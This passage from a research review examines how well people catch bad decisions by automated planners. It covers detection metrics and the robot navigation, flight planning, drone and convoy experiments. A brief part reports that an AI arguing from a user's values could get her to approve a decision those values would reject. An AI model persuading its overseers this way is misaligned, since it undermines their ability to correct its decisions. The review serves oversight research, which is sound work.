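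Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. Some of these cases matter a great deal for oversight. For example, if the robot's user picks Middle because she hasn't noticed the clutter, and the robot then proposes Middle because it hasn't detected the clutter either, a bad plan goes ahead and neither ratio counts it.

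Asking users for their own answer before they see the system's proposal also changes their task. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this, but hardly anyone would plan every delivery by hand before looking at the robot's proposal. Doing the work first gives the user something to compare the proposal with, so she may catch errors she would otherwise miss. It may also make her reluctant to give up her own plan.

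Simpler measures record how much people follow advice, but not whether they should have followed it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Our reviewer accepted 71 of the 100 plans, so her agreement fraction is 71%, but it would be the same if she had picked 71 plans at random. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the system's figure. A user who first guesses 20 minutes for a route, hears 15 from the robot and settles on 17 has moved three-fifths of the way, whether or not 17 is closer to the time the route really takes.

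### Confidence and speed

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture everything people notice. A user may accept a bad plan despite serious doubts that might have led her to check further if she'd had the chance. Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 4, then counted the rating as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. The resulting score runs from −4 to +4, and a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

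The score mixes knowledge with confidence. Someone who is always right but never confident scores zero, the same as someone who is fully confident and right half the time. It would also be a poor basis for payment, because anyone who thought they were even slightly more likely to be right than wrong would do best by claiming complete confidence.

Confidence is most useful if it falls when people are wrong. In Sukkerd and colleagues' study, average confidence differed by only 0.01 points on the five-point scale between cases where the robot's priorities matched the participant's and cases where they didn't. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses meta-d′ to assess how well confidence tracks correctness. Researchers choose a cut-off for high confidence, compare the share of correct answers above it with the share of wrong answers above it, and repeat this for every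 cut-off. Being equally confident about every answer therefore doesn't raise a person's score.

When a robot is already carrying out its plan, how quickly someone notices a fault also matters. Time to detection runs from the moment the fault becomes visible to the moment the overseer reports it. Missed faults have no detection time, which can distort comparisons. Suppose one overseer catches 12 faults, taking 20 seconds each on average, while another catches only the four easiest, taking eight seconds each on average. The second looks faster because her average leaves out the faults she missed. Researchers therefore need to report the misses alongside the times, or record each missed fault as taking at least until the end of the trial to detect.

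How long people take to decide is a separate measure from how well they notice bad decisions, and a quick decision isn't necessarily a careless one. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven design, with no significant difference in accuracy.

### Why trust questionnaires don't measure detection

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected subjective ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. Trust is an attitude towards a system in general, while detection depends on telling its good decisions from its bad ones. Someone who trusts the robot completely and accepts every plan has a d′ of zero, and so does someone who distrusts it completely and rejects every plan.

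Questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust and willingness to rely on an AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This correlation doesn't show whether the trusting participants made better decisions, because following advice more often helps only when the advice is good.

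Asking people to rate their own skill has a similar weakness, because it records what they believe about their abilities. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 relied on such self-ratings and only three tested performance.

### Who decides which plans are bad

All the behavioural measures of detection depend on knowing the right answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the oversight that laws such as the EU's AI Act require. They argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight, and count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, bias or both, and the remedy depends on which of these is affected. Showing the robot's user where the clutter is would help her tell good routes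 from bad ones. Making her fill in a form for each override would probably just make her reject fewer routes, good and bad.

Whether an output is accurate is a matter of fact, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair, and the choice can change the overseer's score a great deal. Suppose a stricter standard reclassified 10 of our reviewer's 17 wrong rejections as correct and changed nothing else. There would then be 25 bad plans, of which she caught 22, and 75 good ones, of which she rejected seven. Her d′ would rise from 1.68 to about 2.5, although she had made the same decisions.

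*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider might set minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of fairness, but it is unclear whether an overseer at the company using the system would be bound by that test. If she applied a different one, the provider could consider her overrides errors even if her employer thought they showed good judgement.

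Anyone checking whether a company's oversight works faces the same problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained, which is cheap but doesn't show whether the overseer catches errors. Or the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect and override its bad outputs. This costs much more, may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change, and is possible only where the auditor can establish which outputs are bad.

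## Do people notice when a planner has the wrong priorities?

Sukkerd and colleagues' 2020 robot navigation study is probably the most direct test of this question. Participants who saw only the plan and its consequences did little better than chance. Those who also saw the alternatives the robot had rejected did much better, but still accepted about a quarter of the bad plans.

### The navigation experiment

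The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They lived in the US or Canada, had each completed more than 50,000 jobs, and had passed a test on how to apply a list of prices to a plan. Each judged the robot's delivery routes by an assigned list of prices. They saw a map of the obstacles and private areas, the robot's proposed route, and accurate estimates of its travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. They didn't know whether the robot used the same prices as they did.

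The study in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) used 48 questions, made from 16 sets of prices with three maps each, and each participant answered three. The robot planned with the participant's prices in 24 questions and with a randomly drawn objective in the other 24, where a better plan was available. After exclusions, a control group of 49 people saw only the material described so far. Another 50 also received contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen plan with an alternative and give the reason the robot didn't choose it.

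### How the robot finds alternatives to show

When the delivery robot's prices are wrongly set at $1 a minute, $3 a collision and $0.50 a private area, it proposes Direct, which takes 10 minutes, with 0.8 expected collisions and three private areas. To build an alternative, the planner picks one concern, such as collisions, and sets a target a fixed amount below the current figure. It then plans again, considering only plans that meet the target, and looks for the one with the lowest cost on the other concerns at its usual prices.

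Suppose the fixed amount is 0.5, so the target is 0.3 collisions. Only Detour meets it. Using Sukkerd and colleagues' template, the robot tells the user that taking Detour would reduce expected collisions by 0.6 and avoid three private areas but take five minutes longer, and that it decided the improvement was not worth the time. Before this explanation, the user had only a map and a total of $24. Now she can apply her own prices. The reduction in collisions is worth $6 to her and avoiding the private areas another $6, while the extra minutes would cost her $5, so she should reject Direct.

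The planner repeats the procedure for each concern. Since no route is faster than Direct, it reports that the travel time cannot be improved. In the experiment, this procedure produced one to three alternatives per plan.

If the fixed amount were 0.1 collisions, Middle would qualify too, and the planner would choose it over Detour because it is three minutes faster. Middle costs the user $4 less than Direct, so she would still be right to reject the robot's plan, but she wouldn't hear about Detour, which would save her another $3. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that requiring only a tiny improvement can produce an alternative too similar to the original plan to show the tradeoff. They suggest setting a larger target, which the planner may miss at a penalty as long as the alternative still improves on the original plan.

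Planning under such limits can be much harder than ordinary planning. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) studies the closely related problem of finding a policy that stays within several limits at once and always takes the same action in the same situation. This problem is NP-complete even if a computer can list every situation, so no known method solves all cases quickly. A robot in a large building might have to settle for an approximate solution.

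If the robot's priorities match the user's, no alternative will suit her better than the proposed plan. A participant who judged each alternative correctly by the user's priorities would therefore never reject a good plan. She could still accept a bad one, because the few alternatives on her screen might not include a better plan.

### What participants got right

Sukkerd and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In their model, these log-odds were 0.75 for a plan that matched the participant's prices and came without an explanation. An explanation added 1.34, and a mismatch subtracted 1.01. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so a mismatched plan without an explanation, with log-odds of 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, had a 44% probability of a correct answer.

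The next table gives all four combinations for a typical participant and question, with the sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) they imply. All the figures are calculated from the fitted model and are not percentages that Sukkerd and colleagues counted.

| | Correct on matched plans | Correct on mismatched plans | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% | 0.3 | 0.31 |
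| With explanations | 89% | 75% | 1.9 | 0.28 |

Without explanations, people accepted 68% of the good plans and 56% of the bad ones. They could hardly tell the two apart, and based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, their d′ could be zero, meaning no ability to distinguish good plans from bad. Most of their success with good plans came from a general tendency to accept plans.

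Garlan describes this tendency as potential overtrust. Trust may be part of the reason, but the task also favours acceptance, because a participant who searches the map and finds no better route will accept the plan even if she has little trust in the robot.

Explanations also leave this leaning almost unchanged in the table, largely because of the form of the model. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations helped more with one type of plan than the other, found no significant difference, and left that difference out of the final model. The model therefore assumes that explanations change the log odds of a correct answer equally for good and bad plans, which raises sensitivity and hardly changes bias. With only 297 answers, they could easily have missed a moderate change in bias.

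They also write that people with explanations were 3.8 times "more likely to be correct", but this figure is a ratio of odds. With explanations, the odds of a correct answer on matched plans rose from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, while the probability rose from 68% to 89%, making it 1.3 times as high. On mismatched plans, the probability became 1.7 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.0 to 7.1. If the other coefficients are held fixed, this corresponds to a success rate between 61% and 85% on mismatched plans with explanations.

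Explanations also raised average confidence by about 0.4, from about 2.8 out of 4, but confidence was as high on mismatched plans as on matched ones. A user who double-checked only the plans she felt unsure about would probably have checked good plans as often as bad ones.

### How far the result carries

The treatment group received both the alternatives, with their consequences, and the robot's reason for rejecting them. The control group received neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A plain list of other routes might have worked just as well, and a third group given only that list would have shown whether it did.

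Several features of the setting made detection easy. The participants could do the arithmetic, knew they had to judge whether the plan was the best one, and saw a bad plan about half the time. The consequence figures were also correct, so anyone who used them properly to evaluate an alternative got an accurate result. The control group's failure is more striking because its members were practised and had every reason to check. The 75% success rate with explanations may overestimate how well a busy person at home would do.

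It is harder to tell in which direction the assigned prices bias the result. An owner who hates having the robot outside her office door might reject a route at a glance, while a participant had to work out from a price list that she should object to it.

Participants didn't have to give a reason, so someone who answered "no" because the alternative's line looked nicer on the map counted the same as someone who had worked out the $7 difference. There seems to be no direct replication. Garlan outlines a follow-up in which users ask about a route of their own, and the planner adds it as a constraint, plans again and explains the consequences. This would help when the planner's alternatives don't include the best one, provided the user can think of it.

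### Inferring priorities from behaviour

Most owners never see a list of the routes their robot rejected, but each trip they watch gives some evidence of its priorities. Suppose the user sees it take Direct and knows what Middle would have involved. Direct saves two minutes but adds 0.2 expected collisions and two private areas. If the robot prices a minute at $1, it can't price a private area at more than $1, or it would have taken Middle. Her price is $2, so this single trip reveals the mismatch. It doesn't reveal the robot's actual prices, because a robot that considered only time would also have taken Direct.

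Very different priorities often produce the same behaviour. Wohlrab and colleagues list seven ways to weight the priorities of a robot that can take two paths. Three of them lead to the shorter path, including one that puts all the weight on travel time and one that puts it all on avoiding collisions. An observer who sees the robot take that path can't tell whether it is prioritising travel time or avoiding collisions.

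Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested how well people draw such inferences and whether a machine can help by choosing what to show them. They used a simulated self-driving car that balanced keeping its distance from other cars against aims such as driving smoothly and reaching its goal. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, so the researchers looked for situations in which the two would drive differently.

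To choose those situations, they needed a model of how an observer learns. If θ is a candidate set of weights, the observer's belief in it after seeing several drives is

P(θ | drives) ∝ P(θ) × P(drive 1 | θ) × P(drive 2 | θ) × …

A perfect reasoner sets P(drive | θ) to 1 if the drive is the best possible under θ, and to 0 otherwise. One well-chosen drive was enough for such a reasoner to eliminate every wrong candidate θ. People can't distinguish a perfect drive from a nearly perfect one, so Huang and colleagues also modeled less exact observers. In the most successful model, the observer keeps a candidate θ if the best drive under it would follow nearly the same path as the drive on screen.

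In the main study, 161 participants watched example drives, then saw six new traffic situations and picked which of four drives matched the car's style in each. Participants scored better after seeing examples chosen with the forgiving model than after seeing the single example that would have been enough for a perfect reasoner. Showing more examples did not help in itself, since the correlation between the number of examples and performance across the conditions was only 0.03.

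Performance depended more on whether participants had seen both sides of a tradeoff. Those who had seen the car cut in front of others but never wait and merge behind did worse on tests of merging behind than people who had seen neither. They apparently concluded that the car always cut in. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between performance and the number of helpful examples, but they devised that way of counting after looking at the same data, so the figure is probably too high. In a follow-up, participants did better with examples that were both informative and varied than with a random selection, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before correcting for multiple comparisons).

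A robot's owner can't control which examples of its behavior she sees. If the quiet corridor is also the fastest route on most days, she may watch the robot take it for months, conclude that it prioritizes privacy, and be surprised the first time speed and privacy conflict. Even if she inferred the robot's priorities correctly, she would still have to compare them with her own and work out whether the difference changes the route.

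### Measuring whether priorities match

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people can teach a robot their priorities more efficiently if they know where its understanding of those priorities is wrong or incomplete. Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the robot's reward function, the formula it tries to maximise, with the person's own.

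*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) validated four measures of how well an agent's reward function matches a person's, using an experiment with human participants. A statistical analysis of the results found two underlying components: feature alignment, which is how similar the features and weights are, and policy alignment, which is how similar the resulting behaviour is. An agent can have policy alignment without feature alignment. When the delivery robot's collision price was set at $5, its weights were wrong but its route was still the best one.

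Telling people an agent's weights helps them understand its priorities. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared several ways to explain a reward function. Direct information about it worked well whether there were few features or many, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload, and understanding fell as features were added. An owner who would read three weights may not want to study thirty. In complex cases, simplified summaries of the reward reduced the workload and supported understanding better than the other indirect methods.

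Specialists also struggle with weights. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error, an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. The agent, in a small grid, had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants compared pairs of reward functions and had to choose the one that fitted the ranking. With only the formulas and the ranking, they chose the function that produced the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing.

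They did far better with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward function rank the same set of runs. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1. The user of the delivery robot ranks Detour first, Middle second and Direct last. A robot that prices collisions at $3 and private areas at $0.50 ranks them in reverse and scores −1. With factory settings of $1 for everything, the robot's ranking matches hers on only one of the three pairs, Middle over Direct, and scores −0.33. A robot whose only wrong price is $5 for a collision scores 1, which is reasonable because the error doesn't change the order of these three routes.

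Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the two rankings. But the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task's measure of success, so it contained no mistakes. A real user would have to rank the runs herself. If she can't tell a good plan from a bad one, her ranking will be wrong and the coefficient will mislead her. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The method is therefore more useful for catching bad weights before deployment, when an expert has time to rank a dozen plans carefully, than for helping the person at the door decide about today's delivery.

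### When the preferences are people's own

Recent studies have begun to use participants' own preferences, usually with language models instead of route planners. They provide more evidence about how mismatches arise and what people expect than about whether people catch a particular bad decision.

A mismatch can begin with the user's own instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between lotteries and wrote a prompt describing their preferences. AI agents then tried to make new choices as the participants would. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through their choices, and only a quarter did so better through the prompt. An agent shown two past choices matched people as well as one given their prompt. Involving users more closely doesn't guarantee a match either. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes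 agents that researchers built with the people the agents would represent. On new scenarios, some agents leaned the same way as their person every time, while others leaned the opposite way almost every time.

People seem not to expect an AI system's choices to differ from human ones. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked participants to make decisions about risk, delayed payments, sharing money and strategic games. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also expected the model to share their own tastes, so someone who liked risk expected it to take risks. Those with more experience of such systems were no more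 accurate.

He and colleagues show how this could lead people to delegate too much. In their model, the harm from a decision grows with the square of its distance from what the user wanted. Suppose the AI chooses what suits the average person, but a user with unusual tastes expects it to choose something halfway between the average preference and her own. She then expects half the true distance and only a quarter of the true harm. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI is likely to last longer, because people who want different things can't all be right about what the same system will do.

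The experiment suggests that users start out assuming the system shares their priorities, which gives them little reason to check its decisions. It doesn't show that these participants would have missed a bad decision, because they predicted decisions without seeing any.

When people see a decision together with the reasons for it, they sometimes give the reasons more weight. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisors for each of them. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When participants were asked which advisor they would consult about everyday dilemmas, they picked the third 40%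 of the time, more often than either of the others.

That may be sensible when someone wants advice, since a challenge from a like-minded advisor can be useful. The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks, and the share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% when the advisor would be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf. Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. Even so, a system that argues from its user's values could get her to approve a decision that those values give her reason to reject.

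## Do people notice when a planner's information or predictions are wrong?

False information can make a planner's bad plan look right, as it did when the delivery robot's map gave 22 minutes for Detour. To notice the error, the overseer needs information that the planner lacks.

In three lines of experiments, people had knowledge that could help them spot a planner's mistakes. Airline pilots knew that storms don't always follow the forecast, drone operators knew their commander's intent, and convoy supervisors received reports that their routing agent lacked. In the flight and convoy studies, many people still accepted a bad plan they could have rejected, and how many did so depended on how the system presented the plan.

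### Flight planning in bad weather

Airliners often change route to avoid storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, built a computer aid for choosing the new route and tested three versions of it with 30 airline pilots, ten to each version. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One version let pilots draw a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The most automated version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

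Layton and colleagues designed one of their four cases to expose a weakness in the aid, which treated the weather forecast as certain. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the aid proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are very changeable and these two could have merged, so a western route was the better choice.

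One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes took the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask the computer and four of the ten who saw its suggestion first. These groups are so small that a gap at least as large as the one between one in ten and four in ten would arise about 30% of the time even if the versions made no difference (Fisher's exact test).

The evidence is firmer for a flight from Portland to Northbrook, on which the computer suggested an acceptable route close to the northern edge of a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who were given its suggestions took that route, compared with two of the ten who drew their own, a statistically significant difference. Six of those ten stayed farther from the storms, which was also acceptable.

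What the pilots said while thinking aloud suggests an explanation. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn south towards the destination or stay north for longer, and with the map enlarged they could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm. These pilots asked what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Most of those who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the weather, and checked the time and fuel. They had the same forecast, but nothing in the task led them to consider what would happen if it was wrong.

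Layton and colleagues consider it a shallow explanation to say that these pilots trusted the computer too much. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots who saw a suggestion first also worked out a route in a different direction, compared with five of the ten who drew their own and three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion. Several of the nine produced the western route but dropped it only because they noticed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then accepted the suggested eastern route without considering how its storms might develop. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. These pilots treated the suggestion as the default and would replace it only with a route that had no faults.

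Planning first has its own drawbacks. The one pilot who drew the eastern route himself had picked each leg by what looked clearest from the last point, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. He too said later that west was better. Another pilot drew a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm, into headwinds. Going south took about eight minutes longer than going north and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had never looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions, 19 went north.

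The computer's suggestions therefore made the routes more efficient when the forecast was accurate enough, and may have made them worse when it wasn't. An airline that measured only fuel and time would see the benefit every day but might not see the harm for a long time.

A fourth case shows how hard it can be to tell why someone has rejected a plan. The computer suggested passing north of a single storm near Dallas, which was three minutes quicker than going south and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. They may have disagreed with the computer's forecast and expected the storm to move farther, or they may have accepted the forecast but given more weight than the computer did to a small risk. Layton and colleagues could not tell which, and they did not count either route as an error.

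### Brittleness

Engineers call a system brittle if it works in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, note that the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Their comparison of the three designs included 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. The researchers concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the options.

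This weakens the case for relying on a person as a backup. A backup is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the system it protects. If the pilot judges the weather partly from the computer's route, he can repeat the computer's mistake.

The designers made a similar oversight. They had predicted that ready-made suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, and had built the San Antonio case to test this. They did not realise that the same thing would happen on the Portland flight until they saw the results. They concluded that designers need to work through how a user might think in each scenario, because general predictions about a design are not enough.

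Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also propose that it warn the pilot when a route passes close to a developing storm, or not suggest such a route at all. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might consider only the routes the computer shows and miss a better one.

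### Drones and the commander's intent

The pilots' advantage over the computer was general knowledge about storms, while the operators in Mercado and colleagues' study had a particular piece of outside information, such as the commander's intent. For each mission, the agent recommended a plan for a team of unmanned vehicles and offered a second as a backup. Each operator completed 24 missions, and the agent was wrong in nine.

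The missions came in three blocks of eight, and the agent disclosed a different amount in each block. The disclosure levels came from a model that *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes. The lowest level covers what the agent is trying to do, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds its predictions and uncertainty. Operators performed better as the agent disclosed more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

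More information from the agent can help even when the agent lacks a relevant fact, because its reasons can show which facts it used. Suppose the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden, and the agent says it chose a plan because it was the fastest. The operator can see that concealment played no part in the choice. If the agent gives only the plan, she has to work this out from the routes. The backup plan probably helped as well, because an operator who rejected the first plan didn't have to invent another. Neither the pilots who drew their own routes nor the delivery robot's user had that advantage.

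Chan describes an experiment on identifying targets in which people performed better when they saw the system's reasoning as well as its proposal, but took longer and had a higher workload. The version with reasoning put much more information on the screen than the others, and participants said more training would have made them faster.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that varied how much agents disclosed about themselves. Performance generally improved when the agent gave its reasons. Further detail sometimes made performance worse, but both studies it cites for this were by Wright and colleagues, so no other group had yet replicated the harmful effect.

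### The convoy experiments

In Wright and colleagues' convoy task, the agent recommended a route change when the map showed a possible hazard ahead. The participant was supposed to reject the change if command had reported that the hazard had cleared. The agent made 18 recommendations over three missions of about half an hour each, and six were bad.

Two experiments each had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier the agent had received its information. In one experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the other, it showed hazards on the proposed route too, and the agent's reasons described how it had weighed the events on both routes.

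The percentages in this table come from the average scores that Wright and colleagues published. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are approximate because they are calculated from those group percentages rather than from each person's scores.

| Hazards on the map | Agent's message | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | Recommendation | 54% | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
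| Current route only | With reason | 19% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Current route only | With reason and age | 44% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 17% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Both routes | With reason | 15% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Both routes | With reason and age | 25% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

When hazards were shown only on the current route, participants who were given a recommendation alone accepted just over half of the bad advice, even though all participants had enough information to route the convoy without the agent. Acceptance varied widely, with six of the 20 accepting all six bad recommendations and two accepting none.

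Giving a reason cut wrong acceptances to 19%, probably because participants had more to check than with a recommendation alone. For example, if the stated reason is to avoid a bomb, a supervisor can try to remember whether command has mentioned one.

When the agent also gave the age of its information, wrong acceptances rose to 44%. Wright and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of this extra detail encouraged participants to defer to the agent. A four-hour-old report may still be correct. The message from command could show whether it was, but participants may have been thinking about the report's age instead.

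Attention to other tasks may also have contributed. Participants who saw the age scored higher on questions about their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, and Wright and colleagues think they may have done so by neglecting the route decisions. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

The group that caught the most bad advice also trusted the agent least. Its average trust rating was 54 out of 84, compared with 59 for participants who saw only the recommendation and 62 for those who also saw the age. Only the 62 was significantly different from the first group's rating. Choosing the most trusted message would have let through more than twice as many errors as giving the reason alone.

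### Were all the wrong acceptances mistakes?

Participants who saw hazards only on their current route had a good excuse for accepting bad advice, because Wright and colleagues had told them that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original. If they accepted every recommendation, they would make some needless route changes but would have no reason to think they were adding to the danger. If they couldn't remember whether command had cleared a hazard, accepting the change was the cautious choice.

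Accepting the recommendation looked less safe when the map showed hazards on both routes. Participants who saw a bare recommendation accepted only 17% of the bad advice, down from 54%, but they also rejected 31% of the good advice, up from 7%. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, both changes are too large to be due to chance, but Wright and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

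d′ was almost the same for these two groups (1.4 and 1.5), but c fell from 0.8 to −0.2. Information about the alternative seems to have made participants more willing to reject the agent's advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Their total score fell slightly, from 14.1 correct decisions out of 18 to 13.2.

Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the task can offset some of the harm from badly chosen disclosures. Their figures for wrong acceptances support this. Among participants who saw the age of the information, wrong acceptances fell from 44% when hazards were shown on one route to 25% when they were shown on both. But wrong rejections rose from 6% to 26%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an unnecessary change of route delays the convoy by ten minutes and a refused warning loses it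 a vehicle, the participants who had less information did better.

The agent's reasons had no significant effect when the map showed hazards on both routes. Participants already accepted little bad advice, so there was less room for improvement, but they still rejected almost a third of the good advice, and the reasons did not help with that either. The messages were also much longer in this experiment. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, summarise the convoy research by saying that succinct explanations reduced misuse of the agent and superfluous information hurt performance. This fits the results with hazards on one route, but neither effect was significant with hazards on both.

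Memory may matter in this kind of task, because supervisors can use a message from command only if they remember it when the recommendation arrives. When both routes had hazards, participants with lower working memory capacity (the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else) accepted more of the bad advice. Working memory capacity accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people, and there was no significant difference when only one route had hazards.

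### Independent information and time to use it

To catch a false prediction, an overseer needs evidence that doesn't share the planner's error. Suppose the delivery robot's map is wrong on ten days out of 100. If its user checks the route against a printed copy of the same map, she will catch none of the errors, however careful she is. If the building manager emails her corrections for eight of those days, she can catch at most eight errors, and fewer if she forgets some of the emails. In the convoy experiment that showed hazards on the current route only, participants received a message about every bad recommendation, but those who weren't shown the agent's reasons rejected fewer than half of the bad recommendations.

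When a pilot checks a computer's route against the forecast, the check is less independent than it may look, because the computer used the same forecast to choose the route. Layton and colleagues' aid also displayed the current weather, which was a better guide to the first part of the flight. Some pilots planned that part from the forecast instead, apparently without realising which display they were looking at. A label was not enough to prevent this, and Layton and colleagues recommend making the difference between the displays much more obvious.

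Barnes and colleagues argue that people and software agents should share decisions partly because they know different things. A person is more likely to understand political implications and changing objectives, while an agent may have precise methods for specific technical problems. On this view, an overseer is most useful where her information differs from the agent's. If she sees only what the agent sees, she can still catch a bad calculation or a wrong priority, but she can't tell whether the information itself is false.

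She also needs time to connect what she knows with the plan. The convoy experiments put only moderate time pressure on the decision itself. Participants had to acknowledge a recommendation within 15 seconds, but the simulation then paused until they chose. On average they took about eight seconds to decide when the map showed hazards on one route, and 11 to 13 seconds when it showed them on both. A deadline therefore can't explain most of the errors, though participants may have hurried to return to their cameras.

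Some jobs, such as missile defence, don't allow a pause. Barnes and colleagues describe how an operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it acts automatically. In Lijo's model of checking, if it takes five minutes on average to find an error, someone with one minute to look will find only 18% of errors, even if all the evidence is in front of her.

When an organisation knows in advance that a person will have information the planner lacks, it may do better to give the planner that information than to rely on the person to catch the planner's mistakes. In the convoy task, an agent that could read command's messages would not have recommended avoiding hazards that had already cleared. A pilot's sense that a gap between two storms is about to close is harder to pass on, because he may not think of it until he looks closely at the route.

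## Do explanations help people spot bad decisions, or persuade them to accept?

An explanation gives an overseer both something to check and a reason to agree. Participants in the robot navigation study caught more bad plans when they saw what the robot had rejected and why. In one of the two convoy experiments, a short reason helped supervisors in the same way. In other experiments, explanations made people agree with a system more often without improving their decisions.

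### Saying what an action is for

Das and colleagues built a restaurant game that shows how an explanation can expose a bad decision. It had 105 players in seven groups of 15. In three of the groups, about 15% of the advice was bad because the recommended action was for a later meal. One of these groups saw only the recommended action. Another also saw its causal links, the later steps or meals that the action makes possible. The third saw the action's subgoal, the single meal it was for.

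| Advice | Causal links added | Subgoal added |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the tomato | for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger | for the salad |
| Move to the gather station | to move the tomato | for the pasta |

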